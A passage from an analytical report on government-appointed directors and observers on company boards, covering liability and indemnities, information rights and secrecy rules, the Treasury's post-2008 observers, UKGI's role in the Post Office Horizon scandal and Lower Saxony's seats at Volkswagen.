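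The conflict is worse for an official who also makes policy for the company. In a separate guidance note, UKGI recommends against putting a department's policy director on the board, partly because this blurs who is accountable for what.

A director who breaches a duty may have to pay damages, return property or hand over profits. Carelessness alone can make a director liable for damages. Directors must show the care of a reasonably diligent person with the general knowledge that the role requires, and those with special expertise must meet a higher standard. For example, a nuclear engineer whom a ministry appoints to a reactor company's board can't defend a careless decision by claiming not to understand reactors. Directors can also commit offences, for example when a company breaks health and safety law with their consent or through their neglect.

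A director's minor role on the board is a weak defence. Taylor received only $2,500 a year and was a nominee director of many companies, but according to Comsure the Privy Council accepted neither fact as a defence.

Courts have some discretion to excuse directors. The trial judge in *Holland* thought that Holland was a de facto director, but would have excused him for the period up to a few days after a senior barrister told him that the companies would lose their tax dispute. The judge would not have excused him for the dividends paid after that. Relief is much harder to get once an official has received a clear warning.

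### Who pays when a claim succeeds

Three sources of money may stand between an official and a judgment: the company, its insurer and the government.

Section 232 of the Companies Act voids most attempts to excuse directors from liability to the company, or to cover that liability with the company's own money. Sections 233 to 235 allow insurance, indemnities against certain claims by outsiders, and indemnities for directors of companies that run pension schemes. According to UKGI's pack, a company can cover a director's liability to third parties for negligence or breach of duty. It cannot cover criminal fines, regulators' penalties, the cost of defending a prosecution that ends in conviction, or claims that the company itself brings. If a company covered its own claims against directors, it would be paying the damages to itself and would recover nothing.

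Directors' and officers' insurance can fill part of that gap. The company buys the policy, and the insurer pays if someone makes a covered claim against a director. According to UKGI, criminal penalties are uninsurable, but a policy may cover the cost of defending a prosecution. Policies usually exclude deliberate dishonesty and cap the total payout, often with a single limit for the whole board.

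In Britain, UKGI's directors also receive an indemnity from the government department responsible for the company, effective from the date of their appointment. The Companies Act restricts only indemnities given by companies, so a department can agree to cover a claim by the company itself against the director. UKGI describes these indemnities as typically broad, but tells directors to check the terms and warns that they may lose the cover if they exceed their delegated powers. It adds that where there is also insurance, the indemnity letter may need adjusting, because the insurer and the department could each expect the other to pay first.

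Suppose a company collapses after its board approved a new factory. The state's director voted for the factory without reading the cost estimates, because the minister was keen on it. The liquidator sues in the company's name, and the court orders the director to pay £6 million.

- The company pays nothing. This is its own claim, so the law forbids an indemnity, and an insolvent company could not have paid one anyway.
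- The insurance policy has a limit of £5 million for the whole board. Legal fees have used up £1 million, so the insurer pays the remaining £4 million.
- The department pays the last £2 million if its indemnity covers negligence and the director stayed within the terms.
- If the department is entitled to refuse, perhaps because the director exceeded their delegated powers, the official owes the £2 million personally.

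The company could have covered the whole £6 million if a customer had sued the director while the company was still solvent. If a criminal court had fined the director £50,000, neither the company nor the insurer could have paid the fine.

### Whether cover makes directors braver or careless

An official who could lose their home if held personally liable for a board decision has good reason to be timid. The safest course is usually to rely on management's papers and vote with the majority, since a claimant would then have to criticise the entire board. Liability cover makes it less frightening to insist on, say, another month of safety tests when the company might later blame the delay for a lost contract. It also helps to recruit competent people, who could earn more elsewhere at less risk.

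The opposite worry is that a director who will never have to pay personally has less reason to read the cost estimates. Both effects are plausible given the incentives, but I would not estimate the size of either without evidence of how officials with and without cover vote.

Directors covered by the British arrangements can still be disqualified or see their careers suffer, and an official who exceeds their authority may lose cover. UKGI also reminds its directors that whether they have breached their duties depends on the process and reasoning behind a decision, not on its outcome. A director who reads the papers, asks about the risks and has the reasons recorded in the minutes therefore has a good defence without relying on an indemnity.

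For a director who wants to defy the government, the main weakness of a government indemnity is that the department that wants a particular vote may also later decide whether the indemnity applies. An official who has voted against the minister may doubt that the department will read the terms generously. An indemnity gives directors more independence if it expressly covers votes against the government's wishes and the department cannot withdraw it for decisions already taken.

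## What directors and observers learn, and what they may pass on

State-appointed directors depend on board papers, most of which managers write. News of a failed safety test, for example, passes from the people who ran the test through their superiors, and reaches the director only if an executive puts it before the board. The director can then tell the ministry only if the law or the company allows it. An observer depends on the same papers, and a contract usually determines how many the observer sees.

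### How information reaches the board

According to the law firm Rose & Partner's *Information Rights and Duties of the Management Board and Supervisory Board*, section 90 of the German Stock Corporation Act requires managers to report on business policy and planning, profitability, sales and the state of the company, and transactions that could greatly affect profits or liquidity. They must also explain why results differ from earlier targets. These subjects are mostly financial, so a safety defect belongs in the reports only if it affects plans or money. The Act separately requires managers to tell the chair of the supervisory board about other important events, but they must first recognise that an event is important.

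A single member of a German supervisory board can demand a report, but the managers deliver it to the whole board. The state's member therefore can't use this right to make a private inquiry for a ministry.

British directors can inspect their company's accounting records at any time under the Companies Act, and courts recognise a broader right to see the documents directors need for their work. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, a director can inspect books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the role. A director who asked for a customer list to help the ministry negotiate its own contract would be misusing these rights.

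### Reports to the state in Germany

Members of a German supervisory board must normally keep the company's secrets, and disclosing them without authority is a crime. LawEuro's *Stock Corporation Act* (2021), a partial English copy of the statute, gives the maximum sentence under section 404 as one year in prison, or two if the company is listed. The maximum rises by a year if the member disclosed the secrets for payment or to cause harm. Prosecutors can act only if the company applies. When the suspect is a supervisory board member, including one who represents the state, the managers whom that member oversees can make the application.

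Section 394 exempts members who joined the board at the instigation of a public authority from the duty of secrecy in the reports they must submit to that authority. (The translation has "local authority", but the German term also covers the federal state and the regions.) The section does not itself create the duty to report, which must come from a law, the company's articles, or an agreement or similar legal act of which the supervisory board has received written notice.

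Even then, the member must leave out secrets that the authority doesn't need for the purpose of the report. If a ministry is deciding whether to put more money into a drug company, its member could probably report that a new drug will arrive two years late, but not how the company makes it.

Section 395 extends the duty of secrecy to the officials who manage the state's shares or audit the company. They may pass on secrets only in official communications, and published audit results must not contain any.

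Reports can still go to many people. Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2025), the office that represents Bavaria in the administrative courts, describes a case about access to files in North Rhine-Westphalia. The court reasoned that section 394 lifted a supervisory board member's duty of secrecy towards the claimants because the region's municipal code created the necessary duty to report. It saw nothing in section 394 that ruled out a large group of recipients, such as a whole municipal council, although it read section 395 as setting some limit on who could receive reports. A company that expects dozens of councillors to read a report has a reason to keep sensitive details out of its board papers.

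### Reports to the state in Britain and Delaware

Britain has no general equivalent of sections 394 and 395. Board papers are confidential to the company, so a government's nominee needs the company's permission to share them. The permission may come from the articles, a shareholders' agreement or a board decision, and it should specify which officials can see the papers and for what purpose. Nomination alone creates no duty to the nominator, so a ministry should not assume that its director owes it regular reports.

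Delaware judges have been more willing to infer permission to share information. If everyone understands that a director represents a particular shareholder, that shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. The company can agree different terms in advance, and the board can withhold material from a director whose interests have become openly opposed to the company's.

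A German official's freedom to report is more secure than a British state-appointed director's because it rests on statute. A British board that dislikes what the director tells the ministry may be able to withdraw its permission to report, unless the articles or a contract protect that permission.

### Inside information and legal advice

Listed companies have to be more careful. Under British and EU rules, inside information is precise, unpublished information that would be likely to move the share price significantly. People who have it must not trade on it, and may disclose it only in the normal course of their work or duties. If a director tells the ministry that an important product has failed its trials, the officials who manage the state's shares may be unable to sell them until the company announces the failure. A government planning a sale may therefore prefer to know less, or to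 keep the officials who read board reports apart from those who trade the shares.

Legal privilege also limits what directors may pass on. It protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers from disclosure in court. A director can normally read the company's legal advice, but passing it to a ministry may weaken the protection, and the ministry may be the company's regulator or its opponent in the dispute. (*Bennetts*, the Australian fire board case, was a dispute of this kind.) This matters for safety because companies often involve lawyers soon after a serious accident, when a ministry most wants to know what happened.

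### Requests from parliament and the public

A board paper becomes harder to keep secret once it is in a ministry's files. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers companies wholly owned by the public sector, but not a private company in which the state holds a minority stake. The Act also covers the ministry, so anyone can ask it for the director's report. The ministry can withhold the report to protect trade secrets or information given in confidence. The company can argue for withholding it, but the ministry makes the decision.

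Parliaments can also ask governments about state-owned companies. In 2010, Green members of the German parliament asked the government about Deutsche Bahn, the wholly federally owned national railway, including its investment in the network, train delays and the Stuttgart 21 rail project. The government withheld the railway's profit forecasts for 2011 to 2014, citing secrecy under the Stock Corporation Act, including section 395.

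Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, held in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 November 2017* that this was not a sufficient reason. Parliament's right to information comes from the constitution, and only interests that the constitution also protects can limit it. The government answers to parliament for the business of any company in which the federal state is the majority or sole owner. The German broadcaster DW reported in *Government 'must answer lawmakers' questions'* that the court had never before extended the duty to such companies.

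The government must use every legal and practical means it has to obtain an answer. Its knowledge also includes what officials remember but never wrote down, so parliament can still inquire into a matter even if a director briefed the ministry on it only orally.

The court accepted that the state has a legitimate financial interest in protecting its companies' commercial information, though it gave this less weight than national security. The government can give parliament a classified answer, as long as it explains why the public should not see it. Deutsche Bahn could not invoke a constitutional right to protect its trade secrets, because the state owned all of it.

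A private company with a small state shareholding is in a stronger position, because its trade secrets have constitutional protection and the court's reasoning about ownership does not make the government answerable for its business. But the court also held the government responsible for information that its subordinate authorities receive from outsiders and use in their decisions, so a report from such a company might still come within parliament's reach.

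### The terms of an observer's access

Lenders and others obtain observer rights through a loan agreement or similar contract, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *Avoiding Board Observer Liability Under Section 11 of the Securities Act*. A government negotiating such an agreement should check five usual clauses.

The attendance clause lets the observer come to board meetings. Unless it also covers committees, the company can discuss a safety problem in a committee without the observer. The clause should also cover decisions that directors make in writing, since those involve no meeting.

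The clause on papers usually entitles the observer to whatever the directors receive. It should also require the company to send the papers to the observer and the directors at the same time, because papers that arrive after the meeting come too late to help the government object to the decision.

An observer does not ordinarily owe the company a director's duties, so the observer's agreement needs a confidentiality clause. For a government observer, the clause has to specify which officials may read the board papers. It also has to allow for requests from parliament and the public, because a ministry cannot sign away its legal duty to respond to them.

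The exclusion clause can remove much of the access that the other clauses grant. It usually lets the company withhold papers, or ask the observer to leave, to protect legal privilege or avoid a conflict of interest. An observer is an outsider, so their presence can endanger the confidentiality of legal advice. A government that regulates the company, lends to it or buys its products also has a conflict on many of the subjects that interest it most. If the company alone decides when to use the clause, it may be able to exclude the observer from a discussion of an accident just by inviting a lawyer. A government can ask for a narrower clause that excludes the observer only from the legal advice and still entitles them to the facts about the accident.

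The last clause sets when the right ends, often when the loan is repaid or the shareholding falls below a certain level. At Tibet Pharmaceuticals, an investment bank's right to choose two observers would end once the investors in a share offering held less than 5% of the company, or once the share price had stayed at $24 or more for 15 consecutive trading days. Ending the right at a high share price makes sense for investors who want a return, but it would work badly for a government worried about a dangerous product, because the company might reach that price by selling the product.

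### How an American court distinguished observers from directors

The leading American case on board observers is *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided in 2019. Tibet Pharmaceuticals' observers, Hayden Zou and L. McCarthy Downs III, were defendants. The company controlled a Chinese maker of traditional Tibetan medicines and offered three million shares to the public at $5.50 each. Its registration statement, the document that American companies file before a public share sale, did not disclose that the medicine maker had defaulted on a loan and lost a court case over it. A Chinese bank later auctioned off the medicine maker's assets, and the share price collapsed.

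Investors sued the observers under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes directors liable for errors and omissions in a registration statement, even if nobody intended to deceive. The section also covers people whom the statement names as performing "similar functions". The trial judge thought a jury should decide whether the observers performed such functions, because the statement warned that they might "significantly influence" the board's decisions.

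The appeal court ruled for the observers by two votes to one. Judge Hardiman gave three differences between them and directors: they could not vote, they were aligned with the bank that chose them and not with the company, and their roles would end automatically and shareholders could not vote them out. He compared them to an outside investment analyst whose views a board respects, and who may have a great deal of influence without being anything like a director.

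The ruling protects observers less than it may seem to, because the court considered only how the registration statement described the two men, not what they did. An observer who gives the board orders may still become a shadow director under English law, the risk at issue in *Standish*. Judge Cowen, who dissented in *Obasi*, thought his colleagues had read "similar" too narrowly. The law firm Proskauer, in *Third Circuit Discusses Important Differences Between Board Observers and Directors* (2019), saw signs that the reasoning might apply outside securities law. Kramer Levin describes the law on observers' liability as little developed.

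An observer is useful to a government that mainly wants information, because the observer is loyal to whoever sent them. The observer attends the meeting in order to report back and can do so openly within the terms of the contract, whereas a director needs a legal basis for showing the ministry a board paper.

### Observers who link competitors

Reporting back becomes a problem when the observer comes from a competitor. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law, bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above certain sizes. The ban applies without proof that the link harmed competition, but the section does not mention observers.

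The American competition agencies think that section 8 covers board observers. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, cites rulings that a company cannot avoid section 8 by giving its agents on a rival's board some other title. The lawsuit concerned, among other things, a Microsoft executive's non-voting seat on OpenAI's board. According to PYMNTS's *FTC, DOJ Weigh Antitrust Issues in Musk's OpenAI Case*, a news report based on Reuters, the agencies' practical concern is that observers can also hold sensitive competitive information. A month before the brief, under pressure from the Justice Department, the Chinese technology group Tencent had given up its right to appoint directors or observers at the games company Epic.

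The brief is an argument to a court, and the agencies took no position on the facts of Musk's case. It may still be a good guide to their policy. The law firm Cadwalader's *FTC & DOJ* notes that the Federal Trade Commission was unanimous, and Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) was still warning companies about closer scrutiny ten months later.

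A state with stakes in two competing chip makers should therefore avoid sending the same official to both boards, and should keep the two boards' papers apart. Withdrawing the official later might not be enough. The agencies argue that information exchanged through such a link can keep harming competition as long as it remains sensitive and the recipient still has it.

### The Treasury's observers after 2008

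The United States used government observers on a large scale after the 2008 financial crisis. The Treasury invested almost $205 billion in 707 financial institutions between October 2008 and December 2009, according to *Capital Purchase Program* (2013), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. The institutions owed the Treasury regular dividends or interest, and missed payments gave it a reason to send observers to their board meetings.

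In February 2009, only eight institutions had missed a payment. That number soon rose to 144. At that point, the missed payments totalled $235 million and $49.8 billion of the investment was still outstanding, according to HousingWire's *GAO says more institutions behind TARP repayments*.

The Treasury could ask a struggling bank to admit an observer, but the bank could refuse. Banking Exchange's *Treasury as boardroom recruiter* counted 48 banks that had accepted and 12 that had declined, among them Saigon National. After six missed payments, the Treasury had the right to appoint up to two directors. The process was slower in a smaller sister programme for community lenders. SIGTARP, the special inspector general for the rescue, describes a policy of sending observers after five missed payments and a right to appoint two directors after eight. Because payments were quarterly, the Treasury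 had to wait 15 months to send an observer and two years to appoint a director.

American Banker's *Treasury Punishes Two Banks for Late Dividend Payments* reported that the first appointments were two directors at First Banks in Missouri and one at Royal Bancshares in Pennsylvania. Most of the Treasury's appointees in this programme had worked in banking for more than 20 years, according to Banking Exchange. They could probably judge a weak loan book better than a civil servant could.

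First Banks owed the Treasury just over $32 million in missed payments when the new directors joined. A later table, Banking Exchange's *TARP participants with Treasury-appointed directors on their boards*, shows that the total had risen to $60.37 million after 15 missed payments. The increase does not mean that the directors failed, because a weak bank may need to keep its cash, regulators can stop it from paying dividends, and the directors owed their loyalty to the bank.

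The programme as a whole made money. By the end of February 2016, the Treasury had received $226.7 billion, almost $22 billion more than it had paid out, and only 16 institutions remained in the programme, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016). These figures do not show whether the observers made any difference. The 60 banks in Banking Exchange's count were only about 8% of the total, so observers can account for little of the gain. Comparing those banks with the others would also be unfair, because the Treasury sent observers to banks that were already in trouble.

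The missed payments were the clearest warning. SIGTARP argued that a missed dividend was a strong indication of a lender's health in the sister programme, where the dividend rate was only 2%. The Treasury could see missed payments without a board seat. Its observers could help explain the trouble, but they arrived long after it had begun. A government worried about an accident would need a trigger that comes before the harm, such as a failed safety test.

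### What managers do not bring to the board

Directors and observers can miss a problem even when nobody lies, because people at each level may leave out a detail that seems minor. Suppose engineers at a battery company find that one cell in 5,000 overheats. Their manager expects a software change to fix it and reports that testing is complete. An executive tells the board that the product is on schedule. The state's director has a right to see the test results but no reason to ask for them, and an observer reads the same reassuring paper.

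Governments can reduce this risk when they negotiate a seat. The agreement can require managers to report certain events, such as any overheating in a test, to the board within days, whether or not they think the event is serious. It can also let the director or observer speak to the head of safety without an executive present. Both terms still depend on someone inside the company recording the event accurately and passing it on.

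The problem persists even when the state owns the whole company. When members of the German parliament asked about train delays, the government replied that nearly all of the information concerned Deutsche Bahn's business operations and was not available to it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that the government had made no effort to get the information. To learn what the company's engineers know, a government needs the power to question them and inspect their records, which a regulator can have without a seat on the board.

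## Officials on the board in Britain and the Post Office scandal

The British government owned all of the Post Office and, from April 2012, had a director on its board. For the next seven years, the company insisted that its accounting system, Horizon, was sound. Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu built, could make money appear to be missing from a branch when none was. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted as a result, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (Press Association, October 2026). Most victims were sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Some went to prison, and some took their own lives. By the end of September 2026, 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation.

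In its 2022 opening statement to the public inquiry, UK Government Investments noted that the large majority of the prosecutions took place before 2012. A government director could not have prevented those prosecutions, but could have helped the government discover much earlier that they were wrong.

### How UKGI stands between ministries and companies

Britain has around 300 arm's-length bodies, public organisations that answer to ministers but have their own managers. Individual ministries used to look after the state's interests as owner. The National Audit Office and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised how they did it, and the auditors found that ministries lacked staff with commercial experience. In 2003 the government set up a central team, the Shareholder Executive, which became UK Government Investments (UKGI) in April 2016. The Treasury owns UKGI but keeps its distance,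 so that other ministries will treat its staff as their own. By late 2024, when UKGI made its closing submissions to the Post Office inquiry, it had about 150 employees and acted as shareholder for 25 organisations.

A government can be a company's customer, policy-maker, funder, regulator and owner at once. UKGI takes only the owner's role. In a 2023 guidance note, UKGI gives the example of the Royal Mint, which makes Britain's coins. The Treasury buys the coins, sets policy for the Mint and provides it with working capital, while UKGI represents the Treasury as shareholder. The division is useful because a customer's interest in cheap coins can conflict with an owner's interest in a healthy company.

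UK Government Investments (UKGI) calls its state-appointed directors "shareholder non-executive directors". They are UKGI employees who receive no extra pay for sitting on a board and should give up the seat if they leave UKGI. Other non-executive directors usually bring expertise in a particular subject, while UKGI's director explains the government's views to the board and tells the ministry how well the board and managers are performing. A shareholder team helps by reading the board papers, suggesting questions and meeting the company's executives. These teams had an average of 1.6 full-time staff in 2023.

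### How an official is told to serve both sides

UKGI's induction pack advises directors to withdraw or resign when a minister and the company want opposite things. It also addresses the problem of what directors know from working in government. Suppose an official on the board learns from the ministry that a minister plans to cut the company's subsidy. The company would benefit from knowing this, but telling the board without permission could breach the Civil Service Code and the law of confidence.

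UKGI suggests stating in the terms of appointment that the company should not expect to receive confidential information that the director has as a civil servant. When a minister is deciding whether to fund the company, UKGI recommends an information barrier so that the director does not learn what the ministry is planning. The company's articles can also acknowledge that the director is partisan. If the state owns all the shares, it can authorise conduct that would otherwise breach the director's duties, unless insolvency is a possible outcome.

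UKGI expects its directors to sit out decisions only rarely, and would reconsider whether a director should represent the shareholder if it happened regularly.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Inquiry, suggested that doing both jobs might take a "super-charged person". UK Government Investments disagreed, arguing that a company and its only shareholder usually want the same thing. It acknowledged that they can differ over money, since the company wants the largest possible subsidy and the government wants to pay as little as it can.

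The officials who sat on the Post Office board during the Horizon dispute had much less guidance. UKGI had no training course of its own until about 2020. Before then, directors largely had to arrange their own briefings when they joined and their own handovers when they left.

### The first government director, 2012 to 2014

Until 2012 the Post Office belonged to Royal Mail. The government had a special share in the parent company, which required its consent for some decisions and let it request certain information, but it had no seat on the board. When the Post Office became a separate company on 1 April 2012, few arm's-length bodies had an official representing the shareholder on their boards. The Post Office was reluctant to accept one, but Vince Cable, the minister responsible, insisted.

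Susannah Storey took the seat. The company limited her freedom to share board papers with the Shareholder Executive, so having a director on the board did not give the government easy access to them. She kept in touch with the Shareholder Executive's Post Office team but did not lead it or brief ministers. She was also on maternity leave for part of her term, and later moved to another ministry.

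The new board first discussed Horizon in May 2012. The chair and chief executive reported that they had met two concerned MPs, James Arbuthnot and Oliver Letwin, and had hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to "give further comfort" to people worried about the cases. The full board had no say in the appointment, but the directors, including Storey, thought bringing in specialists was sensible.

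For about a year, the executives reported that the investigation had found no evidence of a fault. The board asked the company's chief lawyer for a written update in May 2013 and did not get one. On 1 July the executives told the board that Second Sight would publish an interim report a week later and had found no systemic problems. They dismissed as a "red herring" two errors that the company itself had identified.

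The report's criticisms alarmed the directors, who demanded action. By 26 July the company had planned a mediation scheme for sub-postmasters and an outside law firm's review of past prosecutions. The review should have been the breakthrough, but neither the board nor the Shareholder Executive saw the advice that two barristers, Simon Clarke and Brian Altman, gave the company on the prosecutions. No one told them either that the Post Office had relied on tainted expert evidence in court. Storey did not know the advice existed, but she and the other directors could have asked to read whatever the review produced.

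### Advice to ministers, 2014 to 2016

Richard Callard replaced Storey in March 2014. He also led the Shareholder Executive's Post Office team. He worked in the same office as the team and shared board papers with it, so information reached the government more easily than before.

The board had just asked Deloitte, an accounting firm, to examine Horizon. In April and June 2014 the directors received summaries of Deloitte's work by email. These mentioned possible remote access. If someone outside a branch could alter its accounts, the sub-postmaster might not be responsible for a shortfall. The board did not commission a fuller investigation, which UK Government Investments now calls a significant missed opportunity.

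By the end of 2014 the mediation scheme was failing. Arbuthnot withdrew his support in December, when MPs debated the dispute. In 2015 Second Sight completed its final report, which did not settle whether Horizon had systemic flaws. That year the BBC programme *Panorama* also broadcast allegations by a whistleblower from Fujitsu. The Post Office answered each new criticism with a detailed rebuttal.

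Callard's team also advised ministers on Post Office policy, because the ministry had not set up a separate team for that. The team regarded Horizon as an operational matter for the company and advised ministers to stay out of an intractable dispute. Callard, whose job as a director was to give the government a clearer view of the company, accepted at the Inquiry that political and public pressure may have led him to promote a policy of distancing the minister from the problem. UKGI concedes that some of the team's advice between December 2014 and October 2015 lacked balance and objectivity.

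Baroness Neville-Rolfe, who became the responsible minister in May 2015, was not satisfied. That August she asked Tim Parker, the incoming chair of the Post Office, to take a fresh look at Horizon, including the claims of wrongful prosecution. Parker engaged a senior barrister, Jonathan Swift, who completed a report in February 2016. In March, Parker sent the minister a reassuring letter that left out significant concerns raised in Swift's report.

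The minister, the board and Callard's team did not receive Swift's report itself. The Post Office's lawyers had apparently advised that sharing it would waive legal privilege. Executives had controlled what the government's director could see earlier in the dispute, and now the chair did too. But this time Callard's team knew that a barrister was helping with the review, so it could have asked for the barrister's conclusions.

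### The lawsuit and the attempt to remove the judge

The sub-postmasters' group claim reached the Post Office in April 2016. For most of the next two years, the board relied on limited oral updates, mainly from Jane MacLeod, the company's chief lawyer, who reported no cause for concern. UKGI, Callard and the ministry's lawyers received no substantive documents about the case. UKGI admits that they and the board were largely passive. The ministry saw the lawsuit as the company's business.

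MacLeod later gave the Inquiry a written statement but refused to give oral evidence, and the Inquiry could not compel her because she lives in Australia. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that English solicitors' regulators have brought a disciplinary case over that refusal. The case concerns her co-operation with the Inquiry in 2024 and includes no allegation about her advice to the board. According to the article, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of taxpayers' money fighting the sub-postmasters.

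Tom Cooper, who took the government's seat in March 2018, approached the lawsuit differently. UKGI's chief lawyer briefed him on the lessons of an earlier dispute over a nuclear clean-up contract, which were to get written advice on the chances of winning, see the privileged documents and plan for defeat. It took until June to agree a protocol that let him, his team and named officials read the company's legal advice.

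Once he had read it, Cooper began to doubt the Post Office's case on some of the contractual points. He also worried that losing them could undermine the way the company ran its business, and found that it had made few plans for losing. His challenges did not persuade the company or its lawyers to change strategy. He helped arrange a meeting in October 2018 where the minister could press Post Office executives to plan for defeat, but the executives did very little before the judgment. In November he asked whether the civil case might affect past convictions. UK Government Investments says nobody else seems to have made that connection before.

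Cooper held the same seat as Callard, with the same single vote. What he learned in a few months suggests that access to the original documents was more useful than years of management's summaries. But their circumstances also differed in other ways. Cooper had been briefed on what to ask, a trial was approaching, and the ministry had begun to take over policy advice from his team.

In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the contracts between the Post Office and its sub-postmasters, and severely criticised the company. The board then considered asking him to withdraw from the remaining trials for bias. The ministry's lawyers advised Cooper to stay out of the decision, because the government should not be seen to suggest that a judge was biased. He attended the discussions and checked that the other directors understood what might follow if the application failed, but did not vote. Parker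 also abstained, because he had a role at the Ministry of Justice. The company applied to remove the judge and lost.

UKGI regards this as an exceptional case that reveals no basic flaw in the director's role. UKGI is right that companies seldom try to remove a judge, but the reason for Cooper's abstention could easily recur. The more politically sensitive a decision is, the more likely government lawyers are to tell an official to keep away from it. In this case, the government, as owner, had no vote on a decision that could have prolonged a very costly lawsuit at public expense. UKGI adds that ministers do not depend on their director's vote. They can speak to the chair or chief executive directly, attach conditions to funding or replace the chair.

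After the ruling, Cooper had more influence. He played a leading part in replacing the company's lawyers, and he and his team helped obtain government approval for settlement offers. The parties settled in December 2019.

UKGI attributes the earlier Horizon decisions to the whole board and does not record how its director voted on each. The 2019 abstention is the clearest evidence of how one of its officials handled a board vote.

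### UKGI's self-criticism and its defence

UKGI's own board ordered an internal review in 2020, which identified five themes:

- Independence and the make-up of the board: officials were too willing to leave Horizon to the company, and the Post Office board at times lacked the technical or legal expertise to question what it heard.
- Whistleblowing: the board did not properly pursue the Fujitsu whistleblower's allegations.
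- Culture: executives played down sub-postmasters' complaints, and the board did not challenge their defensiveness enough.
- Litigation: the board and the government's representatives were passive for the first two years of the lawsuit.
- Combined roles: the team that represented the shareholder also gave ministers policy advice.

UKGI also found fault with its own monitoring. In its risk registers, it had not explored the possibility that Horizon itself was flawed. Its chief executive and board did not know how many sub-postmasters had been convicted until well into the lawsuit. UKGI has apologised but maintains that none of its staff knowingly concealed the defects or wrongful convictions.

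UKGI's main defence is that its director held only one of several seats and could neither direct nor override the board. This would be strong if Storey or Callard had called for a full investigation of Horizon and lost the vote, but UKGI's account of their years on the board describes no such defeat. A director doesn't need a majority to ask for a barrister's report or to tell a minister that the company's assurances look doubtful. The state also owned every share, so the minister could have replaced directors who refused to investigate.

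UKGI's point about the executives is stronger. They also withheld crucial advice from experienced directors with no connection to the government, who did not discover the truth either. UKGI notes that one inquiry or another was under way throughout 2014 to 2016, so waiting for the result seemed reasonable. But each inquiry ended without a definitive answer on Horizon, and the board did not see one through to a conclusion. Its directors had other urgent problems, including branch closures, pensions and the company's subsidy.

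The warnings that proved right came largely from outside the boardroom. Sub-postmasters had complained for years, MPs had taken up their cases, and *Panorama* had broadcast the whistleblower's claims. The government could have known this without having a director on the board. UKGI accepts that it was too ready to believe the company over the sub-postmasters. A board seat can make that mistake more likely, because an official who reads reassuring company papers every month may come to trust them more than complaints from outsiders.

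Several former ministers told the Inquiry that the Shareholder Executive and UKGI had not communicated with them adequately. UKGI replied that it had no evidence of ministers raising this at the time. That reply carries little weight, because a minister who has not received a warning is unlikely to complain about not getting one.

Some witnesses suggested replacing UKGI's director with an observer or a senior civil servant from the ministry. UKGI doubts that either would have done much to help the board understand Horizon. The evidence supports UKGI on this point. An observer would have received the same incomplete papers, and a ministry official would have faced the same political pressure to keep the minister out of the dispute.

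### What has changed and whether it works

Since 2018 a separate team in the ministry has handled Post Office policy, leaving UKGI to concentrate on its role as shareholder. In 2020 UKGI introduced operating principles for all the organisations it oversees. Under these principles, directors and their teams should now pursue serious concerns first through the board and then, if necessary, beyond it, even if the company is supposed to run its own operations. UKGI also has its own lawyers and training courses, and the Post Office must share with UKGI any legal advice on important lawsuits.

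The government also has more formal power. Since 2020 the Post Office's articles have allowed the minister to give its board directions, although UKGI warns that using this power could weaken the board. The minister has also removed a Post Office chair after the senior independent director, UKGI and others raised serious concerns about his performance. On UKGI's recommendation, two serving postmasters have joined the board, and they tell it directly how the company's policies affect people who run branches. This addresses the central weakness of the Horizon years more directly than more training for officials would.

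UKGI gives two examples of its new approach. When postmasters brought an employment claim, UKGI encouraged the Post Office to get a second opinion from a lawyer sympathetic to claimants and to plan for losing. On the project to replace Horizon, UKGI's director pressed for a board committee, which then required changes to the project's leadership, and the government brought in its own outside reviewers. In both cases directors and officials asked questions their predecessors had not. But both examples are UKGI's own, and neither shows that its director would now uncover something executives were determined to hide.

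The Inquiry's findings on governance could provide an independent judgment, but they appear not to have been published yet. The 13 October 2026 update to the Cabinet Office's page on the Inquiry's recommendations, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), listed only changes to a dashboard and its user guide.

The new arrangements had a small test in 2024, when a YouGov survey of postmasters commissioned by the Inquiry produced poor results, including concerns about how Horizon was working. The board discussed the results in September and November, and by 7 November executives had consulted postmasters about the terms of an independent review and were arranging it. UK Government Investments presents this as evidence that the system works, and the response was faster than in 2013. It also acknowledged that whistleblowers' complaints still took too long to resolve and that too few postmasters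 knew how to make one.

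## Politicians on the supervisory board: Lower Saxony and Volkswagen

The government directors at the Post Office were civil servants, but those at Volkswagen are politicians. Lower Saxony, the carmaker's home state in Germany, sends its premier and another minister to the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. The state has only 20% of the shareholders' votes, but special rules and the employees' representatives on the board give its two members more influence than that share would normally bring. Despite this influence, they learned from the news in September 2015 that Volkswagen had cheated on American emissions tests.

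### The Volkswagen Act

Germany privatised Volkswagen in 1960 under a special law, the Volkswagen Act. The Act capped every shareholder's votes at 20%, however many shares they owned. It let the federal government and Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board for as long as they held shares. Some resolutions of the general meeting needed more than 80% support, and managers needed the consent of two thirds of the supervisory board to build or relocate a plant.

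Under the 80% rule, a shareholder with exactly a fifth of the votes can block these resolutions even if everyone votes, which would not be possible under the usual 75% threshold. Volkswagen also has preferred shares, which generally carry no votes, according to its *Disclosures Required under Takeover Law*, so a fifth of the votes can cost much less than a fifth of the company.

The European Commission thought the Act could deter investors from other EU countries, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's parliamentary background paper *VW Gesetz*. The EU's Court of Justice (EuGH) largely agreed in *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2007). It held that the governments' right to appoint board members broke the rules on free movement of capital, as did the voting cap combined with the 80% rule.

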